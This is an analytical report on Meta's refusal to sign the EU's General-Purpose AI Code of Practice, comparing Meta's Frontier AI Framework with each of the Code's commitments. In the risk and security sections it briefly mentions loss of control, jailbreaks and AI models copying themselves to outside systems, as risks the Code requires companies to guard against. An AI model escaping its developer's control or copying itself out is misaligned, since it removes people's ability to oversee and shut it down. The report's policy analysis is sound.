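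Torchio and Goodger call the late concessions significant. The changes met some of the industry's complaints, particularly about security and publication, but kept the basic system of written frameworks, risk assessments, outside evaluation and reports to the AI Office. Meta had not publicly said which measures it considered unworkable, so it is impossible to say how many of its complaints were met.

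Companies that favour open models did not all want the same changes either. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act* (2025). It welcomed some updates but objected to two categories of systemic risk and to weaker transparency requirements, which it thought would hurt smaller organisations.

### The companies' letter of 3 July

A week before the final text appeared, European business leaders signed a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the American investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, Siemens Energy and TotalEnergies. Mistral AI, the French model developer, and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image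 models, also signed.

Published counts differ, partly because some include associations and the list grew. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) reports that the Financial Times counted 44 chief executives. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counted 46 heads of companies, forums and associations. The initiative's website now lists 58 names.

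The business leaders complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". They wanted to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and the rules for high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026. They were concerned that the general-purpose duties would begin while companies were still waiting for the Code. They did not criticise anything in the Code, which they called "much anticipated".

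In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), experts, academics and organisations working on fundamental rights and consumer protection told the Commission that they opposed any delay. According to Heise, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said she would consider a postponement only if the Code was not ready in time. The Code's publication on 10 July removed that reason, and the Commission kept the August 2025 date for general-purpose models.

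### What Kaplan said on 18 July

Kaplan announced Meta's refusal in a LinkedIn post, which TipRanks reproduced at length. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", said Meta had reviewed the Code carefully, and made three claims against it.

Kaplan began with "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" but did not describe any, in the Code's wording or elsewhere. Some questions were open that day. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that the Commission published its guidelines on who counts as a provider and which models the rules cover on the same Friday, and that the member states had yet to approve the Code. But the guidelines were meant to settle some of these questions, and approval was possible as early as 22 July. Meta could have waited a few days, as other companies did.

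His second claim was that the Code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He had said almost the same about the second draft in February, but without the word "far", even though the security and publication rules were stricter then. He didn't name a measure or the article it exceeded, so readers could not check the claim from his statement. Whether it is correct depends on how much detail Article 55 allows a code to add.

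Kaplan's third claim was that the overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build on them. He said Meta shared this concern with the businesses behind the July letter. But those businesses wrote before the final Code existed, and they asked for a delay to the AI Act, which binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code. Their letter supports the view that European business wanted more time and simpler rules, but it is poor evidence that the Code's measures would harm them. Kaplan offered no estimate or example of his own.

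He also seems to have got some of the names wrong. In the version that TipRanks reproduced, he wrote that 44 businesses had signed, "including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP". Airbus and BNP Paribas did sign, but Bosch, Siemens and SAP are missing from both the initiative's list and the one in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*, published in July 2025. Siemens Energy, a separate company, is on both lists.

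Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reports that the heads of the two companies did want the EU to revise its AI rules, and that Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, had refused to sign a letter asking for a delay because he thought the letter did not go far enough. By 21 July, LatestLY was quoting a version of Kaplan's post that referred to "over 40 of Europe's largest businesses" and named no companies, which suggests that he had edited it.

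Kaplan did not name a specific commitment, measure or chapter of the Code. Since companies can sign the chapters separately, an objection to one would not explain why Meta rejected all three. He also did not repeat his February complaint about open-source models.

### What the other developers decided

OpenAI had announced before Meta's refusal that it would sign the Code. According to The Decoder, OpenAI regarded the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and wanted to expand in Europe. On 18 July, Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Mistral had signed.

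Kaplan cited the letter asking for a two-year delay in the law to support Meta's refusal. Mistral and Black Forest Labs had both signed that letter, but they are also on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code. They evidently saw no contradiction between wanting the law postponed and using the Code once it was available.

On the day Meta refused, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign but first needed to read the documents. He said Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with the industry. Google and Anthropic had not yet stated their positions. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Amazon all later signed.

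Google is the closest comparison with Meta. In February, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, had called the Code a "step in the wrong direction", according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. Google had also argued in its lobbying paper that the requirements went beyond the AI Act. It signed the Code but still voiced concerns. Microsoft, which had lobbied on similar grounds, also signed. Both may have decided that the final changes met enough of their objections, or that easier compliance was worth accepting the requirements they still opposed.

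xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. By September 2025, Torchio and Goodger could write that only one of the largest companies had refused to sign the Code.

### How the Commission responded

The Commission did not reopen the text or publicly debate Kaplan's claims. Its spokesman for digital matters, Thomas Regnier, said that providers who did not sign would "have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and might face more regulatory scrutiny, according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. This was consistent with the guidelines the Commission published the same day.

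Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission to use its power to give the Code, possibly in a stricter version, general validity across the EU if large companies refused to sign. They wanted to prevent companies from escaping the Code's measures by refusing. The Commission relied on voluntary signatures instead, and EU legislators removed the power a year later.

According to Torchio and Goodger, the AI Office announced a one-year grace period for signatories that released models after 2 August 2025, and said it would treat signatories more leniently in future proceedings and fines. But the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models against any provider until August 2026, so Meta gave up little in the first year by refusing to sign.

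## What the Code would have added on identifying, measuring and accepting risks

Kaplan never named the measures he thought went too far, but comparing the Code with Meta's own framework shows what signing would have changed. The first four commitments in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* cover how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. The company writes a safety framework (Commitment 1), identifies the model's systemic risks (Commitment 2), analyses them (Commitment 3) and decides whether they are acceptable (Commitment 4). If they aren't, it adds safeguards and goes back to identifying risks.

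Meta's Frontier AI Framework has roughly the same steps as the Code, although Meta published it five months before the final Code. The table compares the Code's duties with what Meta promised in writing, which may differ from what it did.

| Commitment | Duty under the Code | Meta's framework of February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" | Capability gains are "triggers for further evaluations", with no schedule | Partly met |
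| 1 | "Estimates of timelines" for exceeding the current risk tier | None | Absent |
| 1 | Yearly assessment of the framework's adequacy | Promises updates, but at no set interval | Partly met |
| 1 | Yearly assessment of the company's adherence | None | Absent |
| 1 | Changelog of "how and why" the text changed | No such promise | Absent |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Chemical and biological weapons only | Partly met |
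| 2 | Cyber offence | Three catastrophic outcomes | Met |
| 2 | Loss of control | None | Absent |
| 2 | Harmful manipulation | None, apart from large-scale scams | Absent |
| 2 | Search for other systemic risks | Workshops to find "new catastrophic outcomes" | Partly met |
| 2 | Risk scenarios | Eight threat scenarios | Met |
| 3 | "Model-independent information" | Tracks "the latest technical developments" and consults experts | Met |
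| 3 | Evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour" | Realistic tests, but few stated standards | Partly met |
| 3 | Risk modelling | Maps "potential causal pathways" to each outcome | Met |
| 3 | Estimates of "probability and severity of harm" | Three risk levels, with no estimate of probability | Partly met |
| 3 | Monitoring after release | Will "observe models in their deployed context", with no stated methods | Partly met |
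| 4 | "Measurable" risk tiers based on capabilities | Thresholds based on uplift and on what a model would "uniquely enable" | Partly met |
| 4 | Safety margin | None | Absent |
| 4 | Judgement of overall systemic risk | Judges threat scenarios one by one | Absent |
| 4 | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | "Stop development" at critical, no release at high | Met |
| 4 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a released model if necessary | None | Absent |

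### A schedule for testing, forecasting and review

Under Commitment 1, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting a model on the market. During development it also runs lighter, often automated tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. It can base these trigger points on time, training compute, development stage or who has access to the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and modelled mainly on the Code, suggests testing at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training and before giving the model new tools.

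Between its first tests and those near the end of training, Meta monitors the model's capabilities and investigates further when they reach a certain level. This concentrates effort on the models that need it, but Meta doesn't say how often it checks, so a model could gain a dangerous ability some time before anyone noticed.

A signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It helps the company prepare safeguards in time, but it also gives the AI Office information about future products, so Meta might have had commercial reasons to dislike this duty. The Code treats such information as confidential and subject to change.

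Meta's nearest equivalent, the threat-modelling exercise it runs before an unusually large advance, covers only the next model and gives no dates. Meta says experts disagree considerably about when new capabilities will emerge, but a signatory could allow for that by giving a wide range of dates.

The yearly assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the company asks whether its framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it lists each time it failed to follow the framework, explains why, and plans a remedy if the failure could recur. A serious incident or a safeguard that stops working can trigger an earlier assessment. Meta promised to review how well its framework worked, but not whether its staff followed it.

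The changelog would have taken Meta little effort and helped outsiders a good deal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, four days before the refusal, but the AGORA copy is dated February. If Meta revised the text in July, it left no public record of what changed.

Stelling and colleagues show why such records matter. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but it dropped the promise from its August version. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal review councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified its change, so readers couldn't tell whether the company had learned something or lowered its standards.

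### Which risks the company must consider

Commitment 2 requires every signatory to assess the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever its model can do. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks among risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples in the European Commission's text range from accidents in critical infrastructure to discrimination, mental health and the concentration of power. A signatory must draw on these examples when it compiles its list, but it only has to analyse the ones it finds to be systemic.

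Meta came closest to the Code on cyber offence, where its scenarios include attacks on corporate networks and the discovery of unknown software flaws. It left out radiological and nuclear weapons. That omission may matter little, since METR also leaves both out of its sample tier, arguing that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and that AI cannot overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. The Code also covers accidents, while all of Meta's scenarios involve deliberate misuse.

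The other two specified risks are missing. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Meta added this risk only in its 2026 revision. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Meta's scam scenario involves deceiving people, but Meta defines the harm as economic damage, so the scenario doesn't cover, for example, a campaign to influence an election. This omission is more serious for Meta than for most developers because it builds AI into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where such a campaign could reach a very large audience.

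Two of Meta's criteria for including an outcome help explain the difference. One of them is that the outcome must be "net new." Governments already run influence campaigns, so Meta would have to describe one that is much cheaper or larger than existing tools allow. That criterion is demanding, although fraud met it.

A model that shifts public opinion over several months would probably not meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because people would have time to notice and respond. The Code lists speed and irreversibility only as "contributing characteristics", which make a risk more likely to be systemic but are not required.

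Loss of control may have failed a different criterion, plausibility, because Meta wanted scenarios it could simulate. A signatory to the Code accepts the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Stelling and colleagues observe that Meta never explained why the missing categories fell short, so we can't be sure which criterion excluded which risk.

The "net new" criterion also makes Meta's list depend on what its competitors release. If a rival's model let a small group with little training produce a known chemical weapon, that outcome would be possible with existing tools and so no longer net new. Meta reserves the right to remove outcomes that stop meeting its criteria, so on a literal reading it could remove this one just as the danger became real. Meta may never have intended to use the rule that way, but the Code would have prevented it, because a signatory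 must keep the specified risks on its list regardless of what other models can do.

### Measuring the risk

Under Commitment 3, a signatory's evaluations must meet the standards in Appendix 3. The results must be accurate and reproducible, and must indicate how the model would behave outside the test. Testers must make a serious effort to draw out the model's full abilities, and must get at least as much from it as a malicious user could. The Code describes suitable qualifications for testers, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, and suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 working days.

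Meta already did some of this, since it tested models with the extra tools and software an attacker might use. But it set no standards for reproducibility, testers' qualifications or the time testers should have. The Code doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests, so Meta could have kept choosing its own for each model, as long as each met the Code's standard.

Signatories must also test whether their safeguards withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them) or further training. Meta explicitly promises such testing only for models it is not considering for external release. This is strange, because a released model faces many more attackers. Meta says it designs its evaluations around the planned form of release, so it may have tested other models this way too, but its framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

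Meta's strongest area was risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which a model could lead to harm. Stelling and colleagues gave it 41%, the highest score of the twelve companies they assessed. Under the Code, Meta would mainly have had to extend its method to the risks it had left out.

Meta would also have had to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. The Code accepts estimates in words, and its examples include "moderate" and "critical", which Meta uses. But Meta's levels describe how much a model helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Severity hardly varies in its framework because every listed outcome is catastrophic. Meta could have met this duty fairly easily by adding a rough judgement of likelihood to each scenario.

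After releasing a model, a signatory must keep collecting information that could show the risk is no longer acceptable. It can use user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, privacy-preserving logs, or searches of public forums and known malware. A signatory that uses the model in its own products must monitor the model there too, which for Meta would have included its AI assistant.

Meta said it needed to monitor models after release and would use what it learned to update the framework. It also planned regular threat-modelling exercises to look for new dangers, which few competitors had promised. But it gave no methods or timetable for monitoring.

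### Deciding what is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, each company sets its own limit on how dangerous a model may be, since the Code contains no general one. It does this by describing risk tiers and the safeguards it needs at each. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its explainer on the chapter that companies must set these limits beforehand, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. CSET slightly overstates this protection, because a signatory may revise its framework at any time, though it must record why and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the revision.

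For the four specified risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. A company may use other measures only in addition to capabilities. METR's sample cyber tier includes any model with a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Another tester could check the result by running the same challenges.

Nobody could check Meta's critical threshold in that way, because whether a model meets it depends on what other models can do and on the judgement of Meta's staff. To sign, Meta would therefore have had to rethink the basis of its thresholds, a bigger change than adding a changelog or a forecast.

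Outside reviewers disagree about whether Meta linked its thresholds to safeguards. The Future of Life Institute finds no safeguard levels that correspond to Meta's risk indicators. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for its rules on security, because it restricts access more tightly as the risk rises, but only 10% for its safeguards against misuse. The scores from Stelling and colleagues fit Meta's text better, because Meta specifies who may have access to a high-risk model but says only that mitigations must reduce the risk to "moderate levels" before release.

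A signatory must also leave a safety margin, treating a model as too risky before its test results reach the limit. The margin is there in case the tests missed some of what the model can do, the model improves after testing, or users find ways around the safeguards. Meta has no such margin. It also doesn't ask whether risks that are acceptable separately remain acceptable together.

Meta's written commitment to halt work was stricter than the Code's. Under the Code, a company may continue development only if it judges the risk acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify a capability level at which the company must stop. Meta had publicly promised to stop at its critical threshold if it couldn't mitigate the risk.

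Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 50% for this policy, tying it with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for the highest score. They took marks off because the "uniquely enable" test defines danger relative to existing capabilities. They also note that Anthropic, which has signed the Code, removed its unilateral pause commitments from its public policy in February 2026. Signing therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will keep a promise like Meta's.

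Meta's rule, however, applies only until a model is released, and its framework has no procedure for withdrawing one afterwards. The Code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if that becomes necessary to keep the risk acceptable, and to act early if they can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

### How far other developers were from the same standard

Stelling and colleagues say some of their criteria resemble the Code's provisions, but they did not score companies against the Code. They weighted their four areas of risk management equally. Different researchers did the initial scoring for governance and for the other three areas, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

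Meta came fourth of twelve with 21%, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped write. It did best on analysing and evaluating risk, with 27%, and worst on governance, with 15%. The table shows its scores on the criteria closest to Commitments 2 to 4.

| Criterion | Meta | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling how risks could lead to harm | 41% | 41% (Meta) |
| Describing in words the maximum acceptable risk | 75% | 75% (Meta) |
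| Expressing that maximum as probability and severity | 10% | 10% (Meta, OpenAI and Magic) |
| Defining risk thresholds in words | 50% | 50% (Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Defining how well safeguards against misuse must work | 10% | 75% (OpenAI) |
| Showing that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk acceptable | 25% | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
| Looking for new kinds of risk after release | 50% | 50% (Meta) |

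These marks show that, on paper, Meta wasn't unusually far from the Code. CSET judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices", and most of the duties Meta wasn't already meeting were also new to its competitors. Google DeepMind scored 20% overall, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. Mistral AI had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so. All four companies still signed the Code, so the work involved can't by itself explain Meta's refusal.

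### The same model under both documents

A hypothetical example shows how much the different thresholds matter. Suppose Meta has trained a model that can guide people with little scientific training through complex laboratory work. Testers give volunteers a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a known biological weapon. With textbooks and the internet, 10% succeed. The success rate rises to 40% when they can also use AI models that are already available, and to 45% with Meta's new model.

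Under Meta's framework, the team tests the model further because it has worrying capabilities. The risk isn't critical, because someone could carry out the threat scenario with a competitor's model. To measure uplift, the team compares the new model with existing resources, including other AI models, and finds a gain of five percentage points. If senior staff decide that this gain is not "significant", the risk is moderate and Meta can release the model.

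A signatory would start from the tiers it had already written down. METR's sample tier covers models that greatly increase a non-expert's chances of making a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR decides whether a model belongs there by comparing its benchmark results with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had taken special precautions because the models might have reached a similar level. A new model with similar results is presumed dangerous unless better evidence shows otherwise, whereas its similarity to existing models would have helped it pass Meta's test.

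The signatory would then estimate the likelihood and severity of an attack and add a margin in case the trial understated the model's abilities. In METR's example, it would have to check the identity of users who wanted access to advanced biology, filter and monitor requests, and have experts spend thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. It could not publish the model's weights. After adding the safeguards, it would reassess the risk before deciding whether to release the model.

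The Code doesn't require METR's tier, so a signatory could choose a more permissive one. The signatory could also argue that its model adds little risk when people can already use a similar model. The Code's description of weapons risks gives that argument some support, because it refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and whether a model does that depends on how high the barriers already are.

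Meta judged its models against those of competitors. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had provisions that made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors did. If each company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for everyone else.

A signatory relying on this argument would have to include it in its framework, show why the resulting risk was acceptable and defend it to the AI Office. It couldn't end the assessment just because another model was equally capable, since the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities includes those that "match" the most advanced models. It also couldn't use a competitor's closed model to qualify for the lighter duties for models "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, because it would need enough information about the other model, including its parameters,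 to carry out a full assessment itself.

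## What the Code would have added on security, outside evaluation and reporting

Commitments 5 and 6 cover a signatory's safeguards against misuse and theft. The last four cover what the company tells the AI Office, who inside the company is responsible for the risk, and what the company does after a serious incident. Meta wrote much less about these subjects in its framework than about threat scenarios, so several of the duties have no counterpart there.

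### Safeguards that have to withstand attack

Under Commitment 5, a signatory chooses its own safeguards, but they must withstand attempts to break them, whether by jailbreaking the model or by retraining it. How much they must withstand depends partly on how the company plans to release the model. The European Commission's text gives eight optional examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering what users ask and what the model answers, training the model to refuse, and widening access in stages.

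Meta's own examples overlap with these and include fine-tuning, filters against misuse, staged release, and checks that block users who are under sanctions or in certain places. But Meta doesn't say how hard a safeguard must be to break. It promises to reduce the risk to moderate and lets its staff decide when they have done so.

The more a signatory relies on safeguards when deciding to release a model, the more thoroughly it must test them. If the model can't help anyone make a weapon even with its safeguards switched off, they need little testing. If only the safeguards prevent it from helping, the company must attack them with methods at least as good as the best currently available.

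Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 25% for how precisely it described its safeguards against misuse and 25% for evidence that they would be sufficient. No company scored above 50% on precision or 25% on evidence. Signing would therefore have committed Meta to work that its competitors hadn't yet done well either.

### Protecting the model from theft

Commitment 6 starts by requiring the company to write a security goal stating whose attacks its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The European Commission's glossary describes the outsiders as a team roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months to work, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Insider threats include employees who turn against the company, spies, and AI models that copy themselves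 to outside systems.

Appendix 4 lists 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. Some are ordinary good practice at any large technology company, such as multi-factor authentication, software updates and filters for phishing emails. Others are specific to AI:

- The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the model's parameters.
- It encrypts the parameters in storage and transit, and decrypts them only for legitimate use in temporary memory.
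- At least every six months, it checks which people and programs have access to them.
- It runs models in isolated environments so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere.
- It checks the training data for signs of tampering.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The duty also ends once a company publishes a model's parameters, so it burdens developers of open models less.

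Meta promised tighter security for models it judged riskier, but even at the critical level the protections apply only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

The reference to technical feasibility is hard to object to, since Meta can't do more than is possible. Commercial practicability is a bigger concession, because it would let Meta leave out a protection that cost too much and still comply with its own framework, even for a critical model. Meta would already have stopped developing such a model and would not release it, so theft would be the main way it could still reach an attacker. The Code requires a signatory to reduce the risk from theft to an acceptable level whatever the cost, although it also allows for proportionality and several of its measures apply only "as appropriate".

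Meta also didn't say whom it was protecting its models from. It considered state and non-state attackers when assessing how people might misuse a model, so it could fairly easily have applied the same analysis to model theft.

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta its high mark on security only for setting a requirement at each risk level. Meta received only 10% for specifying which measures would meet those requirements, compared with 90% for Amazon and 75% for Microsoft. Meta may well have had strong internal security that it didn't describe, but Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the Code, had shown that a company could publish more detail.

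### Evaluators from outside the company

Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have independent outside evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025), a commentary for the legal blog Verfassungsblog, calls the use of external evaluators "a controversial provision". Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance for AI companies, welcomed the requirement.

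Independence means the evaluator doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The definition doesn't expressly rule out payment, so an evaluator with many clients could probably accept a fee. An evaluator that earned most of its income from a single developer would be harder to defend as independent. The evaluator must also understand the risk it is assessing, have experience of testing models, and protect confidential information.

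The first of two exemptions from outside evaluation is for a model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Meta could therefore have tried to use Llama 4 as a reference, if it counted as placed on the EU market. That might have exempted a successor of similar ability, but not a much more capable model.

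The second exemption applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early but can't appoint any. The European Commission's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company may then release the model without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Under Meta's framework, external experts take part in risk assessments, adversarial testing and judgements about uplift "where appropriate" or "when appropriate", and Meta decides when that is. The framework doesn't specify how much access or time they get, or whether they may publish what they find. The Code also uses "appropriate" often, but its glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Signatories can skip outside evaluation only if one of the two exemptions applies.

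In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared what eight companies had disclosed about external safety testing with the Code's requirements. Its entry for Meta's Llama 4 reads "Not Mentioned", as do those for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta may have used outside testers without saying so, but the institute found no public evidence of it.

| Company and model | Outside evaluators before release | Longest continuous access |
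|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine organisations, including METR and the UK and US government institutes | More than two weeks, up to three |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, without names | More than three weeks, up to five |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Commissioned, without names | More than five weeks |
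| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Some of these details come from the companies' own survey answers, but they show that Meta's main competitors already did much of what the Code requires, though they would still have had to improve. For example, OpenAI's longest evaluation period was shorter than the 20 business days the Code suggests for most evaluations. OpenAI also had the final say on which parts of outside reports went into its own publications. Under the Code, a signatory must give the AI Office any available reports by its evaluators, and the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings.

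A company could reasonably object that methods for outside evaluation weren't ready. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how external assessments should work, what they should cover, or how companies should disclose and act on the results. Such assessments are also expensive and often depend on privileged access to the model. The Code leaves the choice of method open but sets standards for the evaluators' expertise, access and time. By refusing to sign, Meta also gave up the chance to help settle what is still unclear through the signatories' taskforce. The AI Office chairs this taskforce, which the European Commission says is meant to make the application of the Code coherent.

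Under Commitment 3, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators for responsible testing, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

Meta's open releases would have helped here, because the Code accepts publishing a model's parameters as a way to give evaluators access. Meta's framework allows for releasing both pre-trained and fine-tuned versions, which evaluators could download. But testing a model after release doesn't replace testing it beforehand, when the company can still decide not to release it.

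### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. It can remove information only if national security law requires this. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, its uses and the principles it is meant to follow, including its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a user's first message
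- a detailed argument that its risks are acceptable, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant evaluations, an account of how the testers ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limits, the security goal, and any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers
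- a general account of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months

The random samples matter because a company can make a test look more reassuring by summarising it. If a model scores badly on questions about dangerous biology, for example, the samples might show that it refused to answer, in which case the low score would be weak evidence that it can't answer them. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five aren't enough.

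The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. If it does, it must immediately provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any new developments that change the wider risks. Meta could therefore have kept to a tight release schedule, although it would have had to finish the risk assessment before release.

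A signatory must update the report if something seriously weakens its case that the risk is acceptable, such as an incident or new tools that make the model more capable. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is similarly safe to one that already complies.

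Meta had promised to keep sharing information through model cards and research papers, but it chose what went into them. The Code would have required Meta to submit a Model Report on Llama 4 that included the test results left out of the model card and explained why the results justified the release. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 25% for its commitments to share evaluation results, Anthropic at 90% and OpenAI at 75%.

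Most of the report would have required little new safety work, because it describes assessments and safeguards that other commitments already require. Meta also publishes the architecture of its open models. Describing future plans and any new technique that greatly improves efficiency would have been more commercially sensitive, even though the AI Office must keep this information confidential.

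### Responsibility inside the company

Meta left release decisions to an unnamed leadership team. Commitment 8 requires signatories to clearly assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking whether it is adequate.

The European Commission's text offers one arrangement that counts as sufficient, although companies may choose another:

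1. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
2. Executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates.
3. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and may not also be in charge of research or products.
4. An internal audit function or its equivalent checks whether the system is adequate and reports to the board.

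Separating the second and third roles is important because the head of a product has a strong interest in releasing it on time. Someone with no responsibility for the launch can more easily say that it should wait. Meta involves people from legal, policy and privacy teams in its risk assessments, but its framework doesn't give any of them an independent role in the decision.

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 0% for an executive risk officer, for internal audit and for a board committee that oversees risk. Meta may have had some of these for other purposes, but it gave them no role in its framework. It scored 75% for defined procedures for deciding whether to proceed, which matched the highest score.

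OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, which all signed the Code, also scored 0% for an executive risk officer, and Google DeepMind's overall governance score of 12% was below Meta's 15%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, far more than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk are still in development. Meta's difficulty would have been more organisational than technical, because the people who approve a release would have had to accept more supervision.

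A signatory must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples of such a culture include open challenges to decisions, surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Whistleblower protection is therefore still in the Code, but only as one sign the AI Office can use to judge a company's culture. Meta's framework contains nothing on protecting whistleblowers.

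### Serious incidents

Commitment 9 adds deadlines to the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed, even indirectly, is enough to require a report.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
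| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model's copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. Reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and the company can say that it doesn't yet know some of this and leave the root cause analysis until later. It sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

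Suppose criminals use an agent built on a Meta model to do irreversible damage to an electricity company's control systems. If Meta learns of its model's involvement on 10 March, it has to report by 12 March, even if the attack took place weeks earlier. If it reports on 12 March, the first update is due by 9 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June.

A company can meet these deadlines only if it finds out about incidents, so signatories must look through sources such as police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases. They must also make reporting easier for users and downstream companies by telling them about any direct reporting channels. Finding out about incidents is harder with an open-weight model, because the developer can't see what people do with their own copies.

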